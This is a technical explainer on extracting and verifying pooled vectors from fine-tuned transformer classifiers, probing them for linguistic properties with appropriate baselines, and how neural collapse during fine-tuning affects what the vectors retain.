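In the invented example, the full model gave the oil sentence scores of 0.4, −2.1, 3.9 and 0.6. If a stored vector gives 0.9, −1.6, 3.1 and 0.7, the predicted class is still "Business", but the different scores show that something is wrong with the vector. The test should therefore compare scores and not only predicted classes. Interpreto's option for storing predictions keeps only the predicted class, so the researcher has to run the full model separately to get Z.

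This check detects a wrong layer, a wrong position, a cut on the wrong side of the dense layer, dropout left on during extraction, and rows in the wrong order. It can't detect a mistake that affects the full model in the same way.

### Errors that the check misses

Left padding is one such mistake. DistilBERT's head reads position 0 whatever token is there. If the tokenizer pads on the left, position 0 of every padded text holds a padding token, and [CLS] comes later. The full model and the stored vectors then both use the wrong token, so their scores still agree.

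Left padding also shifts the words' positions. DistilBERT's code numbers positions from the start of the row, including padding, so "Oil" in the 40-token batch would get the embedding for position 30 instead of position 1. Hugging Face advises padding on the right for models of this kind, and Interpreto always does so for classifiers. With other tools, you can quickly check that every row of token IDs begins with the ID for [CLS].

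The check also does not detect truncation. Interpreto sets the tokenizer to cut texts that exceed the model's limit, which is 512 tokens for DistilBERT. The stored vector correctly represents the truncated text, but the label for a probe may come from the full text. If a company appears only in the last paragraph of a long report, an evaluation of a probe for company names would count that report as a failure of the vector, although the extractor never received the name. Few AG News items are long enough for this to matter. With longer documents, a researcher can record the token count before truncation and exclude the texts that were cut, or label only the part that remains.

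An untrained head is easy to create by accident. Loading plain pre-trained DistilBERT into the library's classifier class gives both layers of the head random weights. The library prints a warning, but the model still returns four scores per article, and the check passes because both sides use the same random head. Some official examples load models this way to show how the software works, including one in Hugging Face's *Model outputs* and one on Interpreto's reference page, both with plain BERT. The vectors in such a model come from pre-training alone.

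A random pooler is harder to notice. RoBERTa's classifier has no pooler, but the library's general model class adds one by default. If a researcher loads a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier into that class and stores pooler_output, the vectors have passed through a random matrix and a tanh. Much of the original information survives, so a probe may still do fairly well, and the result looks plausible. But the classifier never computes these vectors, and they change each time someone loads the model unless the random seed is fixed.

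Comparing the predictions with the true labels catches several of these problems. Accuracy near 25% on AG News suggests an untrained head. An unusual pattern of errors, such as almost every Sports article being classified as Business, may mean that the dataset and the model number the classes differently. Poché and colleagues give a similar example of a practitioner who traces an emotion classifier's apparent mistakes to inconsistent class numbers across data sources.

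### Decoder classifiers

CLS_TOKEN returns the first position for any of the library's ForSequenceClassification models, including classifiers built on decoders, where the first token attends only to itself.

The consequences depend on the tokenizer. Llama's tokenizer puts the same start token before every text, so all 1,000 rows of A would be identical and every probe would do no better than guessing. GPT-2's adds no start token by default, so the vector for the oil sentence would depend only on "Oil", and a topic probe could beat chance using only the articles' first tokens. This second case is more likely to mislead someone. Feeding the vectors back through the head reveals the mistake in both cases, because the model computes its scores from a different token's vector.

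The current shared code for decoder classifiers by Hugging Face (2025) uses a linear layer named `score` to compute class scores at every position, then keeps the scores at the rightmost token that is not padding. The pooled vector v is the hidden state at that position, and z = Wv, with no constant term. To extract v, a researcher can store the input to `score` with a hook and select the same position.

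Older versions found the position by counting the tokens that were not padding and subtracting one, which is correct only when the padding is on the right. For example, a nine-token text padded to 12 tokens on the right occupies positions 0 to 8, and the formula correctly gives 8. With padding on the left, the text occupies positions 3 to 11, but the formula still gives 8, which is the sixth token, so the classifier ignores the last three.

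Hugging Face's *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* introduced the current rule in early 2025, but one model, BioGPT, a decoder trained on biomedical texts, kept the old formula until 2026. Sun corrected it in *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* and noted that left padding had produced wrong scores without any error message. Results from older installations are therefore worth rechecking if the tokenizer padded on the left.

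If the model has no padding token, the current code accepts only one text at a time and uses the last position. If the user supplies embeddings instead of token IDs, the code can't identify the padding, so it prints a warning and uses the last position, which may be padding.

Some models also use the same token for padding and for marking the end of a text. The rule then skips a real end marker and selects the token before it. A researcher who finds the last position from the mask would select the end marker instead, and the stored vectors would not reproduce the model's scores.

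## What it means for the vector to contain a property, and how a probe measures it

Once the stored vectors reproduce the model's class scores, a researcher can test whether they contain a property such as the tense of the main verb or the gender of the writer. "Contain" has several meanings, two of which can give opposite answers for the same vector. In the loosest sense, a CLS vector contains nearly everything about the text it came from. Probing experiments use a narrower sense, in which a property is decodable if a stated kind of probe predicts it better than a stated baseline. Most disputes about probing concern the choice of probe or baseline.

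### How much text fits into 768 numbers

A vector of 768 32-bit numbers has 24,576 bits. DistilBERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so encoding a token takes at most log₂ 30,522 ≈ 14.9 bits. A text of 128 tokens therefore takes at most about 1,907 bits, and the longest input the model accepts, 512 tokens, takes at most about 7,630. Real text takes fewer because words are partly predictable from their neighbours. A label with four values takes 2 bits.

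The size of v therefore forces little information to be lost. An extractor could in principle store a whole article in v and leave most of the bits unused. The best evidence on whether trained networks do anything like this comes from attempts to reconstruct texts from their vectors.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) presents Vec2Text, a method for recovering a text from its embedding, a vector that represents the whole text in applications such as document search. Vec2Text first guesses the text from its embedding. It then embeds the guess, and a second model uses the two embeddings and their difference to write a corrected version. On 32-token passages embedded with the search model GTR-base, the first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, with several candidates kept in each round, the method recovered 92%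 of the passages word for word.

With embeddings from an OpenAI model, the exact recovery rate fell from 60.9% for passages of about 32 tokens to 8.0% for passages averaging 81 tokens. Most of the words in the longer passages were still right, so the method did much better by the standard in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), which requires only a text approximately equal to the original. The 92% figure also comes from the most favourable setting. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) applies Vec2Text with different data and settings and warns against treating its results as a replication of that figure.

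When Morris and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to each embedding, search performance fell by about 2%, but the overlap between recovered and original texts fell to 13% of its earlier value. Recovering the exact wording apparently depends on small differences between vectors that hardly affect search.

These embeddings came from search models, not classifiers. A search model learns to put related texts close together and unrelated ones far apart, which rewards detail about each text. The AG News loss rewards only distinguishing four topics. The recovery rates therefore show what a fixed-length vector can hold, but not how much of an article v retains.

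### Mutual information and a one-to-one encoder

Information theory has a precise measure of how much a vector reveals about a property Y. The entropy of the property,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

is the uncertainty about Y before anyone sees the vector. For a yes-or-no property that half the texts have, it is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Y | v) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows v. Mutual information is the difference:

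I(v; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | v)

The extractor computes v = h(x) from the text x alone, so v can't contain more information about Y than x does, though it may contain less. This is the data-processing inequality, I(v; Y) ≤ I(x; Y).

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses this inequality to object to probing. If an encoder gives every text a different vector, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text from its vector and work out any property of it. The encoder loses no information, so I(v; Y) = I(x; Y) for every Y.

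They argue that BERT meets this condition because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many real vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to have exactly the same vector. The same argument applies to a single token's vector, which also depends on the whole sentence. A researcher would then know the answer to every probing question in advance, and could use a perfect probe to learn about language but not about the network.

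Pimentel and colleagues ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic, but 24,576 bits are more than enough to give different texts distinct vectors. Fine-tuning need not change the conclusion either. If training moves the vectors of all Business articles to almost the same point but leaves tiny differences between them, mutual information stays the same, even though no practical method could read anything from those differences. Mutual information falls only if training makes the vectors of different texts exactly equal, as in the sentiment classifier with two vectors.

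The argument is valid, but it mainly shows that mutual information is the wrong measure for comparing vectors. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an encoder that assigns each sentence an arbitrary unique integer. The integer has the same mutual information with every property as BERT's vector, but it is useless to any ordinary classifier. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may make properties easier to extract, and recommend that future work define this ease more rigorously.

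### Information that a given kind of probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied such a definition. They restrict the observer to a chosen set of predictors, the predictive family F. Each predictor f takes a vector and returns a probability for every value of Y. The remaining uncertainty is the average loss of the best predictor in the family:

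H_F(Y | v) = inf over f in F of E[−log₂ f(v)(Y)]

Here f(v)(Y) is the probability that f gives to the correct value, and "inf" stands for the lowest loss that the family can reach or approach. H_F(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no vector. Usable information is the reduction in loss:

I_F(v → Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y | v)

Suppose half the articles mention a company, so the starting uncertainty is 1 bit. If the best linear probe has an average loss of 0.4 bits, v has 0.6 bits of linearly usable information about the property. A better predictor outside the linear family doesn't change this figure. The family must include predictors that ignore v, so that usable information is never negative.

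If F includes every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can increase the amount of usable information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the encrypted and plain versions of a message have the same mutual information with its topic, but a language classifier can use only the plain version. They describe such an increase as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more carefully that computation creates no new information but makes existing information more usable, and that the inequality still holds for mutual information.

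Pimentel and colleagues illustrated the difference by training probes to predict parts of speech in 11 languages from BERT's vectors and from fastText's, which don't change with a word's context. In theory, BERT's vectors can't have less mutual information with the part of speech than fastText's. But in six languages the estimate was lower for BERT, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from finite training data.

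A claim that v contains a property is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the family of probes. Finding that a linear probe can predict the writer's gender from v is different from finding that a small neural network can but a linear probe can't. A linear probe's failure doesn't show that the property is absent, because a nonlinear probe may still recover it.

### Ten tests for sentence vectors

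A probed property has to be simple enough for the result to have a clear meaning. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten classification tasks for this purpose in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, and the five properties that Mohebbi and colleagues tested on BERT come from these tasks. The sentences in the tasks are taken from books and are 5 to 28 words long. Within a task, every class has the same number of sentences.

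Conneau and colleagues tried to prevent probes from succeeding by using cues other than the property being tested. For the tree-depth task, they sampled sentences so that depth doesn't correlate with length, since longer sentences tend to have deeper grammatical trees. In the tense task, no main-verb form occurs in both the training and test sets, so a probe can't succeed by memorizing that "announced" is past tense. In the task of detecting a replaced word, the new word forms pairs with its neighbours that are about as common as the original pairs.

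The table gives test accuracy in percent for three types of input. One is word counts, weighted by how distinctive each word is, which go to a simple classifier. The other two come from encoders that are recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word. Both encoders start from pre-trained word vectors, but one has random weights and the other was trained to translate English into French.

| Property | Classes | Word counts | Encoder with random weights | Translation encoder |
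|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 6 | 22.7 | 73.3 | 80.1 |
| Which of 1,000 chosen words occurs | 1,000 | 97.8 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 8 | 24.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 20 | 41.9 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 2 | 49.5 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Tense of the main verb | 2 | 77.7 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Whether the subject is singular or plural | 2 | 68.9 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
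| Whether the object is singular or plural | 2 | 64.0 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| Whether a noun or verb has been replaced | 2 | 38.0 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Whether two clauses are swapped | 2 | 50.5 | 68.3 | 75.4 |

Probes recovered tense with 89.5% accuracy from the translation encoder and 89.2% from an encoder with random weights, so learning to translate added almost nothing. Word counts alone reached 77.7%, because the verbs in a sentence usually agree in tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common one. The translation encoder had a clearer advantage over the random one for the number of the object (89.1% against 81.9%), but it was much worse at identifying which word occurred.

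A researcher could run these book sentences through the AG News extractor, but it was fine-tuned on news items, which are different. Labelling news items for length, tense or mentions of a company would avoid this mismatch, but the researcher would have to start again on blocking shortcuts.

### Training a logistic probe

The most common probe is logistic regression. For a property with K values it computes

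p = softmax(Mv + a),

where M is a K × 768 matrix and a holds K constants. A yes-or-no property needs only one row m and one constant:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m · v + a)))

Training chooses m and a, 769 numbers in all. The loss is the average of −log p(correct value), usually with a penalty λ‖m‖² that discourages large weights. Each text contributes (p − y)v to the gradient for m, where y is 1 if the text has the property and 0 otherwise. If a text has the property and the probe gives it a low probability, the update moves m in the direction of that text's vector. The loss is convex, so an optimizer run to completion gives the same probe from any starting point, which isn't true of a neural network with hidden layers.

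A researcher fits the probe on one part of the data, picks λ on a second part and measures accuracy once on a third. Copies or near-copies of an article should all go into the same part, or the probe can score well on test articles because it was fitted on copies of them. The test set must be large enough to detect the difference in question. With 200 test articles, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so a lead of three points over a baseline could easily be due to chance.

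### Random labels on 1,000 vectors

A third part of the data is essential because a linear probe in 768 dimensions can fit almost anything. The proof is a counting argument that Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, applied to learning machines. Take N vectors in d dimensions and give each one of two labels, which can be done in 2^N ways. Cover's formula gives the number of these labellings that a plane through the origin can separate perfectly:

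C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

The vectors must be in general position, meaning that every set of d or fewer is linearly independent.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one vector at a time. Each separable labelling of the old vectors remains separable with at least one label for the new vector. If some separating plane passes through the new vector, tilting the plane slightly can put the vector on either side, so both labels work. The number of old labellings that allow both labels is C(N, d−1), because forcing the plane through a given point removes one dimension. Therefore C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and repeating this step gives the sum. For four vectors in two dimensions, the sum is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings.

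Dividing C(N, d) by 2^N gives the probability that a plane can separate random labels. This equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For N = 1,000 and d = 768, the probability that no plane can separate the labels is therefore the probability of getting at least 768 heads in 999 tosses. The expected number of heads is about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so this probability is below 1 in 10^60. The constant a can only make fitting easier. The probability that a plane can separate the labels falls to one half at N = 2d, or 1,536 vectors, which Cover proposed as the natural capacity of a linear unit.

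A probe trained on 1,000 articles with coin-flip labels can therefore reach 100% training accuracy. Real vectors may be close to linearly dependent, and a perfect fit would then need very large weights, which the penalty λ may prevent. Even so, high training accuracy isn't evidence that the vectors contain the property. Cover also showed that fitting random labels doesn't determine the label of a new vector. With these values of N and d, nearly every new vector can fall in either class, depending on which separating plane is chosen.

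On held-out articles with random labels, the expected accuracy is 50%. A researcher can check the whole procedure by shuffling the real labels and training again. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats this ten times and uses the mean result as its baseline. The spread of the results also indicates how high a score can get by luck.

### Linear and non-linear probes

High accuracy on held-out texts rules out simple memorization of the training texts, but a flexible probe can still do much of the computation that a researcher wants to attribute to the vector. Advocates of linear probes want to find information that is easy to access. Conneau and colleagues instead made their training sets large enough to train probes with hidden layers, because a vector might store a property in a non-linear form.

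Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. Any probe's expected loss gives a lower bound on mutual information,

I(v; Y) ≥ H(Y) − loss,

and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, there is no difference between a vector that encodes a property and a probe that has learned to predict the property from it.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tried to separate what a vector encodes from what the probe learns itself. They trained probes to predict 45 parts of speech from the word vectors of ELMo, an older recurrent language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag every time the word occurred, so a probe could only learn the tags by memorizing them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy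 on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points but made the probe far better at memorizing. Dropout, then the usual way to restrain probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity, but a smaller hidden layer, fewer training sentences, or a suitable weight penalty did.

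Pimentel and colleagues object that memorizing words is a normal part of knowing a language, so a good probe shouldn't lose credit for it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on the control task's random tags can come only from the probe. The paper's probe reached 74.48% accuracy on these tags, which made it look like the least selective method, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Control accuracy also depends on the vector, because the vector contains the word's identity, and a probe that finds the identity easily can learn the tags more easily.

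*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes a property. Given these objections, selectivity is more convincing for comparing probes on the same vectors. The linear probe in the table matches the large network but is much less able to memorize, which is a good reason to prefer it for that task.

The control task also transfers poorly from words to whole texts. Common words occur in both the training and test sets, so a probe can learn their random tags in training and apply them at test time. But most articles occur only once, so if each article gets a random label, every probe scores about 50% on held-out articles, and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance.

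The classifier's head can also guide the choice of probe for the pooled vector. In DistilBERT, a linear probe applied after the head's ReLU has the same form as the head's remaining layer. A linear probe on v is more limited than the full head, so it can miss properties that the head could extract. A probe with the head's full form has about 590,000 weights and needs many more than 1,000 articles. Reporting results from both a linear probe and a small non-linear one shows how much the answer depends on the choice of probe.

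### When the task label predicts the property

The vector v almost always contains the predicted class, since the head computes the class from it. Any property that is more common in one class than another is therefore partly predictable from v, even if the extractor has discarded everything else. So probing a fine-tuned classifier requires a baseline that accounts for the predicted class, which ordinary sentence vectors don't need.

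Consider 1,000 texts in two classes of 500:

| | Has the property | Lacks the property |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 400 | 100 |
| Class B | 100 | 400 |

Half the texts have the property, so always giving the same answer is right 50% of the time. Suppose v contains only the class label, so that all texts in A share one vector and all texts in B share another. A probe learns to answer "yes" for A and "no" for B. It is right for 400 texts in each class, an accuracy of 80%. It will do about as well on new texts with the same proportions.

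The result is 30 points above the majority baseline, and testing on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem because the correlation holds there too. The vector does contain usable information about the property, which reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.72, but all of this information comes through the class label. Similarly, a probe for mentions of companies in the AG News model might succeed only because Business articles mention companies more often.

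The correct baseline here is 80%, the best accuracy possible from the class alone. To calculate such a baseline, a researcher finds the most common value of the property within each class, counts the texts that have it, and divides the total across classes by the number of texts. If a probe on a real v scores 83%, it beats this baseline by three points, not 33.

v contains at least the label. The class scores also vary within a class, and a property may correlate with the model's confidence. For example, articles about company profits might get higher Business scores than other Business articles. A probe trained on the four class scores is therefore a stronger baseline than the label alone. If a probe trained on v does better still, either v contains information that the scores don't, or it holds the same information in a form that is easier for the probe to use.

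### Probing within each class

The most direct remedy is to train and test one probe using only class A and another using only class B. If v contains only the label, every vector within a class is identical, so the probe can do no better than always giving the majority answer. That answer is right for 80% of the texts in each class. Sampling 100 texts with the property and 100 without it from each class lowers this baseline to 50%, which makes the result clearer.

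This leaves only 200 texts. If all of them went into training, there would be fewer vectors than dimensions, and under Cover's conditions a linear probe could fit all 2^200 possible labellings. Alternatively, the researcher can train a single probe on 400 texts, 100 from each of the four cells in the table, so that knowing the class does not help predict the property. Conneau and colleagues used the same principle when they sampled sentences to separate tree depth from length.

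Another method keeps all the data and changes the control labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching, which copies a hidden state into another run of a model, will succeed. Success depends on the state's position in the chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control labels are therefore the real labels, shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the mean lead was 0.284 in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

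The equivalent control for a classifier shuffles the property's labels within each predicted class. This preserves the 400-to-100 split but breaks any other connection between the texts and the property. In the example, the control probe would score about 80%, the same as the real probe, so the real probe's score would no longer look like a success.

### Giving the baseline to the probe

Hewitt and colleagues developed a more general method, conditional probing. The usual comparison, which they call baselined probing, subtracts the performance of a probe on a baseline B from the performance of a probe on the vector:

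Perf(v) − Perf(B)

Conditional probing gives B to both probes:

Perf([B; v]) − Perf([B; 0])

The brackets mean that the probe receives both inputs joined into one longer vector, and 0 is a block of zeros that replaces v. If we measure performance by negative log loss, the difference estimates the usable information that v adds to B.

Hewitt and colleagues used each word's context-free embedding as B. On RoBERTa, baselined probing suggested that part-of-speech information declines in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that the information not already available from the embedding persists into deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, the trend was the same with either method.

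The same formula works for a fine-tuned classifier if B is either the predicted class, written as one 0-or-1 entry per class, or the class scores. In the example with 1,000 texts, a vector that contains only the label adds no information to B, so the conditional result is zero.

The two methods can give results with opposite signs. Suppose v contained a single number, equal to +1 for the 100 texts in class B with the property, −1 for the 100 texts in class A without it, and 0 for the other 800. A probe on v alone gets the 200 exceptions right and is at chance on the other 800, for an accuracy of 60%. Baselined probing therefore gives 60 − 80 = −20 points. But v supplies exactly the information that the class label lacks, so the two together determine the property, and conditional probing gives 100 − 80 = +20 points.

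The result still depends on the family of probes. If the number were instead 1 for all 200 exceptions and 0 for the other texts, a 1 would mark texts without the property in class A and texts with it in class B. Logistic regression can give the number only one weight for both classes, and by symmetry the best weight is zero. The conditional gain would therefore be zero, although a separate probe within each class would be 100% accurate and a non-linear probe could also find the pattern. Conditional probing with a linear probe is convenient when there are many classes, but a null result is worth checking with separate probes within the larger ones.

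### Comparing with word counts and the pre-trained model

Even a property that v contains beyond the task label may have nothing to do with fine-tuning. The same probe on other inputs, with the same division into training and test articles, helps to locate its origin:

| Baseline | Input to the probe | Meaning of a higher score for v |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | None | The property is predictable from v |
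| Task label or class scores | The classifier's output | v has usable information beyond the output |
| Word counts | One count per vocabulary word | The extractor made the property more usable than word counts do |
| Random weights | Vectors from an untrained network | Training made the property more usable |
| Pre-trained model | Vectors from before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning made the property more usable |

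Word counts take the least computation of these and are often hard to beat for topic-related properties. If a probe predicts company mentions with 95% accuracy from word counts and 85% from v, the property is still decodable from v, but the extractor has made it less accessible than it was in the text. A vocabulary of 30,000 words gives the probe 30,000 weights, compared with 768 for v, so the researcher should choose the penalty λ separately for each input.

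The pre-trained model is the natural reference for claims about what fine-tuning added or removed, but its [CLS] vector alone can mislead. Suppose a probe scores 60% on the untuned [CLS] vector, 75% on the average of the untuned token vectors and 72% on v. The 75% score suggests that the network already had the information and that fine-tuning mostly moved it to the classification token. Comparing v only with the untuned [CLS] vector would make it seem that fine-tuning had taught the network the property.

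## What fine-tuning keeps in the vector and what it removes

In measurements on text models, fine-tuning lowers some probe scores by a few percentage points and raises others, mostly in the upper layers. In theory, long enough training could remove much more. The AG News loss rewards only the separation of the four topics, so the vectors of each class could move towards a single point, leaving little besides the topic for a probe to recover.

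### Why the loss favours identical vectors within a class

The theoretical argument concerns the input to the last linear layer of the head, which is v in a fine-tuned Vision Transformer or a decoder classifier and u = ReLU(W₁v + b₁) in DistilBERT. For a Business article, the loss −log p(Business) is a convex function of this input, and the average of a convex function over several points is never lower than its value at their mean (Jensen's inequality). So if every Business article in the training set had the mean Business vector instead of its own, the average loss on those articles would fall or stay the same. The squared length of the mean is also no greater than the average squared length of the vectors, so a penalty on squared length would fall or stay the same too.

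This reasoning treats each training vector as a free variable, a simplification that theorists call the unconstrained feature model. They have proved that the best solution in several versions of this model puts each class at one point. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, object that the model leaves out the input data. A real extractor computes all its vectors from the texts with one set of weights, and training may end long before two very different Business articles get the same vector.

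*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the theory to deep networks. Its vision transformer predicts from the last image patch, and the paper applies its definition of collapse only to the vectors at that patch. The theory therefore covers the pooled vector but not the other rows of the table. The result also describes the best possible solution, and a few passes of fine-tuning may not come close to it.

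DistilBERT's extra dense layer weakens the prediction for v, because articles with different v can have the same u. Even if u were identical for all Business articles, a probe on v might still find a property that a probe on u can't.

### The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho reported the effect in trained image classifiers and named it neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). The terminal phase begins when the network classifies every training example correctly and training continues anyway. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, describe four properties that appear together:

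- **NC1:** the vectors of each class converge to their class mean.
- **NC2:** the class means, measured from their common centre, approach equal lengths and equal angles, with the angles as wide as possible.
- **NC3:** each row of the last weight matrix lines up with the mean of its class.
- **NC4:** the classifier chooses the class whose mean is nearest.

With C classes, the cosine between any two centred class means approaches −1/(C − 1). For two classes this is −1, so the means point in opposite directions. For the four AG News classes it is −1/3, an angle of about 109.5 degrees, and the means sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. All pairs of classes are then equally far apart, so the means would no longer show that Business news resembles World news more than it resembles Sports.

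Wu and Papyan also list the conditions under which researchers expect collapse. The number of classes must not exceed the vector's dimension plus one, the classes must be equally large, similar inputs must have the same label, and training must continue past zero errors towards zero loss. Four classes in 768 dimensions easily satisfy the first condition. The usual three passes over the training data in fine-tuning may be far too few to satisfy the last.

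### What the measure NC1 can miss

Researchers usually track the first property with a single number, also called NC1:

NC1 = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Σ_W is the within-class covariance. To compute it, we subtract the class mean from each vector, multiply each difference by its transpose, and average the matrices within each class and then over classes. Σ_B is the between-class covariance, which we compute the same way from the differences between the class means and their common centre. The pseudo-inverse Σ_B† acts like division by Σ_B in the directions where the class means differ and gives zero in all other directions. The trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal entries. NC1 measures the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, and it approaches zero as the vectors in each class converge to their class mean.

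Take four articles in two classes, with vectors of only two numbers:

| Article | Class | Vector early in training | Vector late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (3, 1) | (2.1, 1) |
| 2 | A | (1, −1) | (1.9, −1) |
| 3 | B | (−1, 1) | (−1.9, 1) |
| 4 | B | (−3, −1) | (−2.1, −1) |

The class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0) both early and late in training. Early on, the first number differs from its class mean by 1, so its within-class variance is 1. The variance of the two means is 4, so NC1 is half of 1/4, or 0.125. Late in training, the within-class variance is 0.01, so NC1 is 0.00125, a hundredth of its earlier value.

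The second number hasn't changed. It doesn't affect NC1 because the two class means don't differ in it. If it is 1 for articles that mention a company and −1 for those that don't, a linear probe can distinguish the two kinds of article perfectly at both times.

The centred means of C classes span at most C − 1 directions, so for AG News, which has four classes, NC1 measures variation along at most three of the vector's 768 dimensions. An NC1 near zero shows that vectors in the same class lie close together along those three directions, but they can still differ along the others. Full collapse is a much stronger condition because it requires every vector to equal its class mean.

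*Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) gives an example from fully connected networks with six hidden layers, trained on four image datasets. In the last hidden layer, NC1 fell by two to three orders of magnitude, but the paper's own ratio for within-class variability rose from 0.01–0.11 to 0.26–0.72. Researchers therefore can't infer from NC1 whether fine-tuning removed a property and have to probe for it.

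### Ten image classes recovered from five labels

Yang and colleagues tested how much information survives when a network appears to collapse. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional image network, with only the five merged labels. The measures of NC1 and NC2 behaved as they would in a collapse to five classes.

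Within each merged class, however, the vectors still formed two groups that matched the original classes. To measure the separation, Yang and colleagues reduced each merged class's vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep close neighbours together, and divided the result into two clusters. They then trained a linear classifier on the full vectors, using the ten clusters as labels, and tested it on the original ten-class test set. It was over 93% accurate, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

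Yang and colleagues set the number of clusters in advance and used the true labels to match clusters to classes. But the boundary between airplanes and dogs came from the vectors, even though the loss did not reward it. The ten groups appeared earlier in training than the five merged ones, and the finer structure remained after 1,000 passes over the data.

The result depends on the network and the classes. It didn't appear in VGG, another convolutional design, and it was weaker on CIFAR-100's 20 official groups of related classes. In the vehicle group, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but remained separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When Yang and colleagues instead merged the 100 classes at random, the original classes separated much better. By analogy, an AG News extractor might separate oil prices from company mergers more readily than it separates two kinds of merger.

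That analogy is a guess, because ResNet-18 is not a transformer and these networks were trained on images. A pre-trained text model also has much structure already when fine-tuning begins. A warning about small differences still applies, however. A linear probe can use a tiny but consistent difference if its weights are large enough, and a penalty on large weights can make the probe miss it. A researcher who suspects this can subtract from each vector the mean of its predicted class, then rescale what remains before training the probe.

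### Evidence of collapse in transformers

Image networks collapse to very different degrees. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that in Papyan and colleagues' experiments, within-class variation was around one ten-thousandth of between-class variation on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On a subset of ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, within-class variation was larger than between-class variation. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) reports no collapse on ImageNet validation images in a ResNet-152, and none when altered copies of the training pictures kept the network from reaching 100% training accuracy.

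Transformers can show neural collapse, at least on easy data. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) trained a small Vision Transformer on MNIST. NC1 first fell below 0.05 after 400 to 420 passes over the data and levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021. A standard BERT fine-tuning run makes three passes, which suggests that it ends early by the standards of this literature. The comparison is loose, because a pre-trained model starts much closer to a solution.

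The choice of optimizer also affects collapse. AdamW, the usual choice for fine-tuning transformers, shrinks the weights in a separate step, while the older Adam with weight decay includes the shrinking in the gradient. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared optimizers in about 3,900 training runs on small image networks. Under AdamW the networks never reached full collapse, mainly because the last weight matrix didn't align with the class means. But in the AdamW run with the best alignment, NC1 was 0.01, as low as for any optimizer in the comparison. So AdamW doesn't prevent the vectors from tightening around their class means, which is the part of collapse that matters most for a probe. Zhao and colleagues say that preliminary results on a Vision Transformer largely agree.

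For fine-tuned text classifiers, the closest measurement is in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned BERT to detect toxic online comments (CivilComments) and to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI). NC1 fell in the first few passes through the training data and then stayed roughly constant. It didn't approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps, and its values for training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

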